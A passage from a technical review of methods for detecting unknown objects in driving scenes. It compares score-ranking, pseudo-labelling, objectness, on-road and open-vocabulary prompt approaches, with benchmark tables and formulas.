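$$u = \frac{1 + \text{number of known boxes that fit their class no better}}{n+1}$$

A score below 0.05 means that the box fits worse than about 95% of comparable known objects. In one example, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe a "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a score of 0.002 and a real horse 0.92. In another example, a zebra that looked much like a horse was not marked as unknown.

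On BDD100K, the choice of layer affects AUROC more than ranking does. Averaged over the two photograph collections, the plain distance at PLUM's layer has an AUROC of 94.4, and ranking raises it to 96.3. Ranking with features from near the end of the network gives an AUROC of 86.6. However, ranking does cut FPR95 from 39% to 19%.

Lee and colleagues ran the older methods on the same test and applied their background-box check to each. For the COCO and Open Images photographs, the last column shows how far each method's AUROC on background boxes was from 50, the value for a method that ignores the scene.

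| Method | FPR95, COCO photographs | FPR95, Open Images photographs | Distance from 50 on background boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 | 79.0 | 6 and 5 |
| Energy | 60.0 | 56.0 | 14 and 15 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.0 | 59.5 | 14 and 27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.5 | 39.4 | 8 and 4 |
| VOS | 45.9 | 37.0 | 13 and 13 |
| SAFE | 23.9 | 14.0 | 43 and 44 |
| PLUM | 24.4 | 13.9 | 4 and 6 |

SAFE and PLUM have almost the same FPR95, but SAFE can distinguish driving images from borrowed photographs almost perfectly without using a detected object. Its good result is therefore weak evidence that it would mark a deer on a road as unknown. In the VOC version, Lee and colleagues also took the known objects from COCO, so that known and unknown objects came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, to roughly chance level. VOS's AUROC hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the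 2025 finding that VOS largely loses its advantage in such a test.

Other irrelevant clues can also raise scores on this test. With the transformer detector Deformable DETR, only 3% of the boxes in BDD100K images touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third of those in the borrowed photographs. This helps any method that rates boxes touching the edge as more likely to be unknown. PLUM doesn't benefit from this, and its full ranking lowered AUROC with this detector from 95.8 to 94.4.

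PLUM leaves every box in place and needs no additional pass through the network. Its gain is entirely in sorting.

### Checking the label with a second model

Other recent methods use large models trained on far more kinds of objects than the detector was. RUNA (2025) and UNI-OOD (2026) train small additional modules on a few examples, then use CLIP to compare the contents of a box with the name of its predicted class. RONIN, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (2026), uses an image generator to repaint the box as the predicted class. If the detector labels a deer as a horse, the repainting turns it into a horse, whereas a real horse should still look much the same.

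Görnhardt and colleagues use SAM 3, a model that finds objects matching a short text prompt. If the detector labels a box "cow", their method, SAM3-O2D2, uses SAM 3 to search the image for cows. The box keeps its label if SAM 3 finds a cow with enough confidence and an IoU of at least 0.2 with the original box. Otherwise, the method changes the label to "unknown".

They list these results for Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K, with the figures for the other methods taken from earlier papers:

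| Method | AUROC, COCO photographs | AUROC, Open Images photographs | FPR95, COCO photographs | FPR95, Open Images photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 92.9 | 91.9 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| RUNA | 93.9 | 96.8 | 16.9 | 10.0 |
| UNI-OOD | 95.9 | 98.5 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 rows cover only a small part of the test images. On the full sets, RONIN's AUROC dropped to 78.4 and 83.9, while SAM3-O2D2's stayed at 98.0 and 98.5.

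SAM3-O2D2 took about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, on top of the detector's running time. The fastest version of RONIN took 0.48 seconds, and RONIN repaints the image once for every class the detector predicts.

Görnhardt and colleagues also tried a harder test, with known and unknown objects in the same COCO photographs and a detector trained on VOC. SAM3-O2D2 had an AUROC of 94.1 and an FPR95 of 16% on this test, while RONIN had 81.7 and 51%. When the known and unknown objects came from separate images, SAM3-O2D2 had 97.5 and 7%. BDD100K does not yet have a test with both in the same images. SAM3-O2D2 also did worse on small objects, with an AUROC of 90.8 compared with 98.3 for large ones in the separate-image test.

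At the usual cut-off, the method flags 5% of the boxes in the VOC images. Nearly all of these apparent false alarms were detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it. SAM 3 failed to confirm a real, correctly labelled object in only 0.3% of cases. A vehicle would still have to tell detector mistakes apart from real unknown objects, because a false "car" on an empty road shouldn't become an obstacle marked "unknown".

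Mistakes that both models make are more worrying. In one photograph the detector labelled a pineapple a "potted plant", and SAM 3 confirmed the label. An autorickshaw labelled "car" might likewise not be marked as unknown.

SAM3-O2D2 again improves only the sorting. SAM 3 could search for other objects, but the method prompts it only with classes that the detector has already reported. If the detector draws no boxes, SAM 3 doesn't search.

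## Learning to find objects without class labels

If a detector draws no box around a deer, a better score can't help it find the deer. To box more unknown objects, the detector has to learn what objects look like regardless of class, even though its training labels cover only known classes. Some methods estimate where the unlabelled objects are in the training images and train on those estimates. Others train the detector to predict how well a box fits an object of any class. Only two of the methods below, UNCOVER and ADOS, were designed for driving. Most results for the others come from everyday photographs.

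### Guessing where the unlabelled objects are

ORE, the open-world detector that Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN to find possible unknown objects. During training, it excludes every proposal that overlaps a labelled object, then labels the remaining proposal with the highest objectness score in each image "unknown". Such a label, which no person has checked, is called a pseudo-label. In a photograph of a horse and rider with an unlabelled deer behind them, the deer may well be the highest-scoring region left. ORE would then learn the deer as "unknown", whereas an ordinary detector would learn it as background.

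ORE also keeps an average feature vector, or prototype, for each known class and for "unknown". If f is the feature vector of an object and pᵢ is the prototype of class i, the penalty is

$$\ell(f,p_i)=\begin{cases}D(f,p_i) & \text{if } i \text{ is the object's class}\\ \max\{0,\ \Delta-D(f,p_i)\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where D is the distance between the two and Δ is a margin, set to 10. Training pulls a horse towards the horse prototype and pushes it at least 10 away from every other prototype, including the one for "unknown".

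After training, ORE computes the energy of each box and compares it with two curves, one for known objects and one for unknown objects. It marks the box "unknown" if its energy is more likely under the unknown curve. Joseph and colleagues fitted these curves to held-out images with labelled unknown objects, and much of ORE's success depends on those labels. The full method cut the number of unknown objects detected as a known class from 13,396 to 8,234, but only to 12,064 without the energy step. *OW-DAR* (Ye, Xi and Luo, 2026) lists an unknown recall of only 1.5% for ORE without that step on a COCO benchmark.

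OW-DETR (2022) applies pseudo-labels to a transformer detector. Its candidates for unknown objects are the queries that were not matched to a labelled object during training. *PROB* (2022) explains that OW-DETR scores each candidate by the average activation of the image features in its box, then labels the top five as unknown. It picks five in every image, so in a photograph of an empty motorway it labels pieces of sky, tarmac or crash barrier as unknown objects.

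Ammar and colleagues improved the guesses in OW-DETR++ with DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without any labels. Their program prepares the pseudo-labels before training:

1. It groups the locations in the image by the similarity of their DINOv2 features and discards the largest group, which is probably background.
2. It clusters the features again more finely and smooths the edges of the resulting regions.
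3. It keeps only the clusters that get more attention from DINOv2 than the image does on average.
4. It draws boxes around up to three separate regions in each cluster and drops any box that overlaps a labelled object with an IoU above 0.3.

An image can therefore have no pseudo-labels or a large number of them. Ammar and colleagues tested the methods on their mixture of VOC and COCO photographs, and fitted ORE's curves without labelled unknown objects:

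| Detector | Source of pseudo-labels | Unknown recall | Unknown objects with a known label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | Objectness of proposals | 7.5% | 8,279 |
| OW-DETR | Activation of ordinary features | 13.4% | 41,643 |
| OW-DETR+ | Activation of DINOv2 features | 28.4% | 28,354 |
| OW-DETR++ | Clusters of DINOv2 features | 36.0% | 13,470 |
| ORE with MAVL | A model trained on images and text | 50.2% | 6,008 |

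The three versions of OW-DETR differ only in their pseudo-labels, as do the two versions of ORE, so better pseudo-labels account for all of the improvement in each. However, MAVL was trained on outside data with human labels, which may well have covered some of the classes that count as unknown in this test.

### When the training images don't contain the unknown objects

Pseudo-labels work best when the unknown objects appear in the training images. For example, if the images contain deer without boxes, a correct pseudo-label trains the detector to classify deer as unknown instead of background. If the images contain no deer, the pseudo-labels fall on other things, such as sheds and bits of fence. This may be why OW-DETR++ located unseen objects well on OpenImagesRoad but often gave them a known label.

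Pseudo-labels should therefore help a car most with bins, strollers and trailers, which appear without bounding boxes in ordinary driving recordings. They should help less with a mattress or a new type of scooter.

The pseudo-labels are also limited by the detector that makes them. Ye and colleagues describe a bias towards known classes, because a network that learned objectness from labelled people and cars gives low scores to objects that look like neither. In their example, ORE misses a clearly visible skateboard. Such an object gets no pseudo-label, so training continues to treat it as background.

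Wrong guesses can hurt known classes too. In *CAT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that adding unknown objects to the task substantially reduces a detector's ability to find known ones, and that a fixed selection rule can't guarantee that training moves in the right direction. Their detector combines the network's own guesses with regions from selective search, an older algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels by colour and texture, and adjusts the balance between the two during training.

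Another source of error is known objects that annotators missed. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) points out that these missed objects blur the boundary between known and unknown classes. In nuScenes, for example, a distant but visible car without a box may be the best candidate for an "unlabelled object" in an image. A detector trained on that pseudo-label would learn to mark distant cars "unknown".

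### Predicting how well a box fits

Some methods avoid pseudo-labels by changing what objectness measures. In an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the proposal network learns a yes-or-no answer, and an unlabelled deer counts as a "no". A detector can instead learn to predict the IoU between its box and the nearest labelled object. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, train this prediction, s, with the penalty

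$$L=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\left|s_i-IoU_i\right|,\qquad P=\{i: IoU_i>\eta\}$$

If a box overlaps a labelled dog with an IoU of 0.8, training moves its score towards 0.8. The training loss leaves out boxes whose IoU is below the threshold η. A box on an unlabelled deer has a low IoU with every labelled object, so training never uses it as an example of a bad box. The hope is that a tightly fitting box looks similar whether it surrounds a deer or a dog.

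Zhang and colleagues also traced where their detector lost 15,704 unknown objects in a COCO-based test with 20 known classes. Before the final filters, 67.3% of them had a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A version of the detector with only known classes gave all of these objects a known label. For example, it labelled 66% of the trucks "car".

The team then added a "not known" output, which covers both unknown objects and background. Wrong labels fell to 0.4%, but the detector still found only 0.5% of the unknown objects. Another 61.1% of them had a box marked "unknown" that was left out of the final 100 boxes for the image. The selection favoured boxes with a high "not known" probability, and the median was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects. Background plausibly scores higher because a patch of sky, for example, looks less like any known class than a zebra does.

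Reversing the order of these boxes raised unknown recall to 37.6%, and selecting boxes by predicted fit raised it to 43.5%. With the second method, mean average precision on known classes was 62.4, less than a point below the version without an "unknown" label. Most of the gain in recall therefore came from correcting a bad ranking, and the learned fit score added about six points.

In Montoya and colleagues' test, the BDD100K detector boxed about one in 20 unknown objects. The *NEST* results suggest that it may have located more of them and then discarded the boxes. Nobody has yet traced missed objects in this way on driving images, and a detector that starts with many candidate boxes will cover some objects by chance.

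*NEST* also assigns each unknown object to a broader group, such as "animal" or "vehicle". It builds each group from the features of its known members and leaves room for new members. With 60 known and 20 unknown COCO classes, it picked the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, or 26.7% of all unknown objects. A car could use the group to distinguish an unfamiliar animal, which may walk into its path, from a stationary object such as a fallen tree.

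### Using reconstruction error

OW-DAR, the detector of Ye and colleagues, relies on the fact that plain background is easier to predict than an object. During training, the program hides 60% of the values in the image's feature map, and a small network fills them in. Its errors tend to be low on walls and sky and higher on objects with complicated shapes. The program averages the errors over each candidate region and fits one curve to foreground errors and another to background errors. A region with average error E then gets a soft pseudo-label:

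$$s(E)=\left(\frac{W_{fg}(E)}{W_{fg}(E)+W_{bg}(E)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

W_fg and W_bg are the heights of the two curves, and γ controls how strict the label is. When γ is 1, a region whose error is three times as likely for foreground as for background gets a label of 0.75.

On a COCO benchmark with related classes grouped together, OW-DAR reached 52.1% recall on unknown objects in the first task, compared with 33.3% for the detector it builds on. *NEST* reports 30.8% for the same task. OW-DAR's recall was still 51.8% with random candidate regions, so it depends little on the source of the candidates.

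Ye and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive textures and partly hidden surfaces can also produce high errors. Both are common in street scenes, in foliage, brickwork and railings. The published results include no driving images.

### NAN-SPOT and a more thoroughly labelled test

Retraining a detector takes a lot of computing time. NAN-SPOT, the method in *Beyond Known Objects*, leaves a finished Deformable DETR unchanged and looks for signs of an object in its last hidden layer. For a feature vector z, it computes the negative-aware norm:

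$$\lVert z\rVert_{NAN}=\frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i \text{ above zero}}$$

The vector (3, −1, 2, −2) has absolute values that add up to 8 and two positive entries, so its norm is 8/2 = 4. The norm of (1, 1, 1, −1) is 4/3, or about 1.3. Large values concentrated in a few active units therefore give a high norm. On average, unknown objects are closer to known ones in this norm than in the detector's confidence. But the norm is also high for small fragments and for boxes at the edge of the image.

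NAN-SPOT therefore gives the norm to a small classifier, along with the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the edge. A box with high objectness but a confidence below 0.25 is labelled "unknown". The classifier trains in about a minute, while the detectors it was compared with take 140 to 476 GPU-hours. But like ORE, it needs labelled unknown objects. Training used 80% of the 504 images in COCO-OOD, and the rest were used to choose the confidence threshold.

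For testing, the team relabelled COCO-Mixed and removed ambiguous images, such as one of a bowl of soup in which each vegetable might count as an object. The resulting set, COCO-Open, has 890 images with 4,943 known and 1,853 unknown objects. *Beyond Known Objects* claims a fourfold increase in unknown objects based on a count of 433 in the original, but Li and colleagues list 2,533 for a set of the same name and size.

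| Method | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open | A-OSE, COCO-Mixed | A-OSE, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 1,296 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 770 | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 326 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% | 104 | 308 |

PROB fits a single Gaussian distribution to the features of labelled objects and treats anything that matches it as an object. Hyp-OW chooses pseudo-labels by their similarity to known classes.

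The relabelling roughly tripled A-OSE for most methods, although the detectors were the same and the images were nearly the same. With the sparse labels, most of the detectors' errors had gone uncounted. Three of the A-OSE figures for COCO-Open exceed the number of unknown objects in the set, so they must be counts of boxes rather than objects.

NAN-SPOT's lead in recall is small. Its recall on COCO-Open was 37.4% without the norm, about the same as PROB's, and the norm adds 1.8 points. Its advantage in A-OSE is much larger, but part of that may come from the confidence threshold, because any box labeled known with confidence below 0.25 loses that label. *Beyond Known Objects* shows a few CODA images in which NAN-SPOT marks road barriers as unknown, but gives no recall or precision for driving scenes.

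### UNCOVER: how much of the box is object?

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, built a detector for driving that runs at 26 images per second on a data-centre graphics card. They started from YOLOX, a fast single-stage detector, and added an "unknown" class and an occupancy score. The score predicts what share of a box labelled objects cover:

$$t_{occ}=\frac{\text{area of the box covered by labelled objects}}{\text{area of the box}}$$

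Suppose a predicted box 100 pixels wide and 50 tall lies entirely inside a lorry 300 wide and 100 tall. The IoU is 0.17, so a detector trained on IoU learns to give the box a low score. The box's occupancy, however, is 1. Occupancy suits unknown objects because a detector that has never seen a mattress is unlikely to find its exact edges. UNCOVER marks a box as "unknown" if its class score is too low to keep but its occupancy is high enough.

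The detector learned from street scenes mixed with photographs from COCO or LVIS, which has many more labelled classes. Objects outside the eight driving classes became examples of "unknown". UNCOVER therefore learned from labels for many things that the driving dataset leaves out, so some of its test objects are not strictly unknown. For example, COCO and LVIS both label traffic lights, which count as unknown in the BDD100K test.

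The team measured recall at an IoU of 0.5 with up to 100 "unknown" boxes per image. These results are for versions trained with LVIS:

| Test images | Unknown objects | Recall, trained on Cityscapes | Recall, trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Bins, bags, wheelchairs, animals, trailers, caravans | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| BDD100K | Traffic lights and signs | 39.4% | 84.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Small items on the road | 58.6% | 55.8% |
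| ObstacleTrack | Obstacles on the road | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| AnomalyTrack | Animals, unusual vehicles and other objects | 93.8% | 100% |

The high scores at the bottom are based on very few objects. The published recalls are all multiples of 1/16 for AnomalyTrack and 1/45 for ObstacleTrack, which suggests 16 and 45 objects respectively. The Cityscapes result is less encouraging, because it covers ordinary street objects that are often small or partly hidden.

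Occupancy did better than predicted IoU on Cityscapes (15.7% against 11.7%) and Fishyscapes (58.6% against 52.5%), but made almost no difference on BDD100K. Average precision on known classes stayed at about 36, the same as for plain YOLOX.

Schmarje and colleagues also trained PROB and OW-DETR on Cityscapes. On Fishyscapes, PROB's recall was 4.4% and OW-DETR's 5.0%. Neither was trained on the extra photographs that UNCOVER used, and the team suspects that transformers need more training images than Cityscapes provides. Even so, their low recall suggests that good results on COCO may not carry over to the road.

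### ADOS: is the object on the road?

*Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) defines which objects a detector should find, which the phrase "any object at all" does not. An object of interest is an agent that decides its own movements, an obstacle where vehicles or people may travel, or something that gives information about traffic rules. Everything else is background, so a ball counts if it is on the road but not if it is on a balcony.

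Their detector, ADOS, is a Faster R-CNN whose proposal network predicts IoU and an On Road Object (ORO) score. To compute the training target for ORO, the program takes the lower third of a box, enlarges it by 30% and removes the part inside the original box. This leaves a strip around the foot of the object:

$$ORO=\frac{\text{drivable pixels in the strip}}{\text{all pixels in the strip}}$$

Pixel labels show which parts of the image are drivable, including roads, pavements and open ground. If the strip around a traffic cone has 1,000 pixels and 800 of them are road, the cone's ORO is 0.8. A window in a wall would score close to zero. ADOS marks a box "unknown" if the classifier labels it as background but its predicted IoU is above 0.5 and its ORO is above 0.4. It keeps at most ten such boxes per image.

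Bunel and colleagues measured recall on CODA's real driving images. Because CODA doesn't label every object, they measured precision on 400 images from the CARLA driving simulator, in which every object has a label.

| Detector | Recall, CODA | Recall, CARLA | Precision, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| Faster R-CNN with ordinary objectness | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN with predicted IoU | 10% | 11% | 16% |
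| ADOS | 8% | 10% | 21% |

Predicting IoU more than doubled recall on CODA. The ORO score then raised precision in the simulator but slightly lowered recall. ADOS had an advantage there because it was the only detector the team fine-tuned on CARLA images. The fine-tuning also made it worse at ordinary detection, lowering its mean average precision on COCO from 40 to 24. Bunel and colleagues conclude that ADOS doesn't yet perform well enough for a safety-related system.

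### More objects, or fewer shadows and walls

A detector that responds only to familiar shapes will miss unfamiliar objects, such as a mattress lying in the road. If engineers loosen its criteria for what counts as an object, it will also box things that merely have clear outlines, such as the shadow of a tree, a painted arrow or a section of wall. The looser detector scores better on most tests because they report recall and don't count false boxes.

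At the rates reported for the simulator, if there were 1,000 unknown objects, the Faster R-CNN with predicted IoU would find 110 of them and draw about 580 false boxes. ADOS would find 100 and draw about 380 false boxes, roughly a third fewer, but almost four in five of its "unknown" boxes would still be wrong.

Schmarje and colleagues report false positives only for the road surface, where Cityscapes has a label for every pixel. Away from the road, many of UNCOVER's apparently false boxes cover real but unlabelled objects. The rate therefore includes false detections caused by shadows and markings on the road, but not those on buildings.

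| Version of UNCOVER | False-positive rate, Cityscapes | Recall, Cityscapes | False-positive rate, Fishyscapes | Recall, Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60% | 15.7% | 1.26% | 58.6% |
| Without the "unknown" class | 0.03% | 13.6% | 0.08% | 48.1% |
| Without the occupancy score | 2.13% | 8.4% | 2.09% | 55.8% |

Occupancy improves both measures, so a gain in one doesn't have to worsen the other. The "unknown" class is less clearly worthwhile, because it raises recall by two points on Cityscapes and ten on Fishyscapes but multiplies the false-positive rate by 16 to 20. A car that brakes for every "unknown" box might work better without this class.

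UNCOVER's optional depth filter targets the shadows and markings. The distance to a flat road changes steadily from one row of pixels to the next, while an upright object is at nearly the same distance from top to bottom. The filter measures the change in depth at each pixel and keeps a box only if at least 30% of its pixels show little change. On Cityscapes this lowered the false-positive rate from 0.60% to 0.46% without reducing recall. The filter mainly affects nearby boxes, because depth maps show little change at long range, so distant boxes pass automatically.

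The depth filter and ADOS's road score should catch different mistakes, so it would be sensible to test them together. A shadow would get a high ORO because it lies on the road, but the depth filter should reject it because it has no height. The road score should catch a shopfront, which is upright and would pass the depth test but has little road around its base.

The same problem occurs in indoor photographs, where Ye and colleagues found that SGROD, a detector that uses pseudo-labels from the segmentation model SAM, marked large areas of wall and floor as unknown objects. SGROD's unknown recall was 48%, compared with 17.6% for PROB. Adding SAM to PROB raised its recall to 46.8% but tripled its A-OSE from 2,014 to 6,109.

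False positives also increase on unfamiliar roads. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) used recordings from India to test models trained on German streets. All of the models marked many stretches of ordinary road as obstacles, and they marked more at night.

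## Detectors that take text prompts

Most of the detectors in the last section learned what an object looks like from a few dozen labelled classes. An open-vocabulary detector learns from many more. YOLO-World, a fast 2024 detector, was trained on Objects365 (photographs with boxes for 365 classes) and on large collections of captioned images. Its training data include boxes around horses, strollers and traffic cones, and an engineer can have it detect any of them by typing the name. Some objects can still be unknown to such a detector.

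### Matching regions to words

A text encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns each name in the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, w. The image side of the detector produces an embedding e of the same length for each region. During training, the embedding of a region that shows a horse moves towards the embedding of the word "horse". On a new image, the detector measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

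$$\text{sim}(e, w_k) = \frac{e \cdot w_k}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert}$$

The detector gives the region the name with the highest similarity, if that similarity exceeds a threshold. The similarity score is close to the weighted sum in an ordinary classifier, except that the weights come from text. Engineers can therefore change the class list without retraining, but each class still covers every region whose embedding points in roughly the same direction as the embedding of the class name.

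In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) distinguish two designs. Late-interaction models, which they say include YOLO-World, compare text and image only at the end. Early-fusion models such as Grounding DINO mix the words into the image features before choosing any boxes, so the score for one name depends on the rest of the prompt. Early fusion handles complex descriptions better but adds computation.

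### A loose horse and three prompts

Suppose a car's detector has the prompts "car", "person" and "bicycle", and a horse has escaped onto the road. The horse's region might get these scores:

| Text | In the prompt? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| car | yes | 0.03 |
| person | yes | 0.16 |
| bicycle | yes | 0.08 |
| object | no | 0.20 |
| horse | no | 0.85 |

The detector labels the horse "person" at a threshold of 0.1 and draws no box at 0.3. An ordinary detector makes the same two mistakes, but this one would have recognised the horse if the prompt had included the word "horse". Adding that word fixes this case, but doesn't help with other objects missing from the prompt, such as a mattress. Adding "object" produces a box that the car could treat as unknown, but only at the lower threshold.

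Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that open-vocabulary detectors still rely on a closed list of classes, now set by the prompt instead of the training labels. They ran seven of these detectors on 4,952 COCO images, prompting them only with COCO classes absent from each image, so every box was an error. The detectors drew between 113,000 and 1.5 million boxes. The largest total is exactly 300 per image, which looks like a cap on the output, so the counts alone are not very informative.

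The team pooled these errors with the correct detections from an ordinary run and looked for a score threshold that would separate them. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, only 22% of the remaining boxes were correct, even for the best detector. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the remaining boxes correct discarded more than half of the correct detections.

Early-fusion models such as Grounding DINO may be most likely to mislabel an unknown object when the image contains nothing named in the prompt. Ruis and colleagues show Grounding DINO confidently detecting a "tractor" in a picture of a golden retriever. The error usually disappears if the prompt also names something that is in the picture, such as grass. They trace it to the attention step, which divides a fixed total weight among the words in the prompt and so cannot give them all zero. If so, a model prompted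 with "person" and "car" is more likely to label a horse "person" on an empty country lane than among parked cars, although nobody seems to have tested this on road scenes.

### Why a longer list doesn't settle it

An engineer could add hundreds of hazards to the prompt, but most will be absent from any given image, and each absent one can produce false boxes. Ruis and colleagues measured this on LVIS by prompting for one class at a time. A version of LLMDet, an early-fusion detector, had an average precision of 46.6 but drew 2.4 false boxes per absent class. When they raised the threshold until that figure fell to 0.05, LLMDet's average precision dropped to 12.5. YOLO-World's average precision dropped only from 24.5 to 23.8.

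Even at 0.05 false boxes per search, a car that searched for 200 absent hazards one at a time would get about ten false boxes per image.

Ruis and colleagues propose adding meaningless tokens to the prompt and discarding any box that matches them, which gives the model an option for objects the prompt doesn't name. This raised MM-Grounding DINO's average precision at the stricter threshold from 14.8 to 30.6. The method removes false boxes, but it also removes the box around a real object, such as a horse, if that box matches a meaningless token, unless the engineers keep those boxes as "unknown".

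Miller and colleagues had tried something similar with random strings such as "braxl". Using 100 of them cut errors by 84% for one detector, OV-DETR, but lowered its mean average precision from 43.0 to 40.1. Other detectors either changed little or lost many correct detections. The team also tested lists of real nouns, though only on image classifiers. Longer lists reduced both accuracy and the ability to reject unlisted classes.

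### "Object", "obstacle" or "something"

The alternative is a prompt general enough to cover everything. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas et al., 2025) tests five such prompts on 179 images from the Lost and Found dataset. Each image has one labelled obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels, so the test excludes tiny, distant obstacles. A box counts as a detection if its score is at least 0.1 and its IoU with the labelled obstacle is above 0.5.

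| Prompt | Grounding DINO: found | False boxes per image | YOLO-World: found | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 86% | 10.5 | 12% | 0 |
| object, animal, person | 93% | 14.2 | 47% | 3.1 |
| object on the street | 91% | 11.4 | 74% | 1.1 |
| obstacle on the street | 66% | 8.7 | 5% | 0.01 |
| something on the street | 56% | 13.4 | 22% | 0.4 |

A Faster R-CNN trained on COCO found 21% of the objects, with 3.8 false boxes per image. Grounding DINO is far better, but the wording of the prompt has a large effect. Replacing "object" with "obstacle" cuts YOLO-World's recall from 74% to 5%, although the two prompts mean almost the same thing to a person. The false boxes are hard to judge because, as in CODA, most ordinary road users have no labels.

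Wording also affects how well the boxes fit. Grounding DINO found slightly more obstacles with "object on the street" than with "object", but its average recall over stricter IoU thresholds was 57% instead of 74%. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) points out that these models give too much weight to individual nouns and neglect words that relate them. This may partly explain the lower recall, as "on the street" may restrict the search less than intended.

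Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to place objects at random points on the road. Grounding DINO had blind spots, areas of a scene where it repeatedly missed whatever object was placed there. These appeared even when every object was a robot. An object's position seemed to matter more than its type. The blind spots differed between scenes, models and prompts, so engineers can't map them once and reuse the map.

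### Adding "unknown" to YOLO-World

*From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, British Machine Vision Conference, 2025) presents a method that doesn't depend on finding the right word. It leaves YOLO-World's weights unchanged and adds three things.

The team first tunes the embeddings of the known classes on driving images. The embedding of "car" starts as the text encoder's output and shifts towards what cars look like in this dataset.

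They then construct an embedding for unknown objects. The word "object" is a natural start, but it also matches cars and people. The method therefore takes the average direction of the N known classes and subtracts part of it from w₀, the embedding of "object":

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}, \qquad w_U = w_0 - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{w}}{\lVert \bar{w}\rVert}$$

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. "Object" is (0.8, 0.6), the known classes point towards (1, 0), and α is 0.4, the value the team used. Subtracting α times (1, 0) from "object" gives a new embedding, (0.4, 0.6). The similarity of a car at (1, 0) falls from 0.80 with "object" to 0.55 with the new embedding, while that of a horse at (0.6, 0.8) rises from 0.96 to almost 1. The detector now favours objects unlike the known classes, rather than objects in general.

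This doesn't help if the horse matches "person" even better. For such cases, the team trains a small network for each known class that maps the image features into a space of its own. YOLO-World computes features at several scales, since a nearby pedestrian and a distant one fill very different numbers of pixels. Each class has a reference point, or anchor, μ at each scale j, and training uses this penalty for class i:

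$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|Z_i^+|}\sum_{j}\sum_{z \in Z_{ij}^+}\log\frac{e^{\mu_{ij}\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_m\sum_{z' \in Z_{im}} e^{\mu_{im}\cdot z'/\tau}}$$

Z⁺ contains the mapped features from real examples of the class, while Z also includes other classes and background. The penalty falls when people lie close to the "person" anchor and everything else lies far from it. OpenDet's contrastive training has a similar aim, but here each class has a separate space, so adding a new class doesn't disturb the old ones. After training, the score for a location is

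$$S(z) = -\max_i \mu_i \cdot z$$

If real people typically have a product of 0.9 with their anchor, their S is −0.9. A horse whose best product is 0.4 has an S of −0.4. With a cut-off of −0.6, the horse loses its "person" label and becomes "unknown". A region also becomes "unknown" if it matches w_U, and a region that matches no embedding is background.

### Results on the driving benchmark

The team's benchmark uses camera images from the nuScenes family and all 23 original classes. In the first task, ten vehicle classes are known, while pedestrians, animals and obstacles such as cones, barriers and debris count as unknown. The table combines the main results with results for partial versions of the method. The row for fine-tuned YOLO-World comes from the supplement to the preprint, *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024).

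| Detector | Unknown recall | A-OSE | Mean average precision, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 0.5% | 2,897 | 25.1 |
| EO-OWOD (2024) | 1.4% | 223 | 22.4 |
| YOLO-World with the prompt "object" | 2.1% | 12,316 | 21.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the known classes | 4.9% | 20,039 | 30.0 |
| Tuned classes and new "unknown" embedding | 24.5% | 18,241 | 30.0 |
| Tuned classes, anchors and plain "object" | 28.8% | 1,653 | 28.2 |
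| Full method | 45.5% | 1,724 | 28.1 |

Fine-tuning alone made YOLO-World better at detecting vehicles but worse at leaving other objects unlabelled. The anchors cut the number of wrong labels by about 90%. Many of the objects that had been mislabelled were then correctly detected as "unknown", which also raised recall. EO-OWOD had a low A-OSE only because it drew very few boxes.

The test images contain about 72,000 pedestrians and obstacles. If the evaluation used them all and A-OSE counts objects, the full method marked 45.5% as unknown, mislabelled about 2% as vehicles and produced no matching box for roughly half. In the second task, where pedestrians were also a known class, it found 40.8% of the remaining unknown objects, compared with 3.2% for plain YOLO-World.

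Li and colleagues don't report precision for the "unknown" boxes, so it is unclear how many fell on walls and shadows. The method is also somewhat sensitive to α. Recall was about 38% with α at 0.2 or 0.8, which is still higher than with the plain prompt "object".

*YOLO-UniOW* uses a similar approach, but with a learned "wildcard" embedding instead of a calculated one. Larger versions of the model find more unknown objects.

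### Unknown, or only unnamed?

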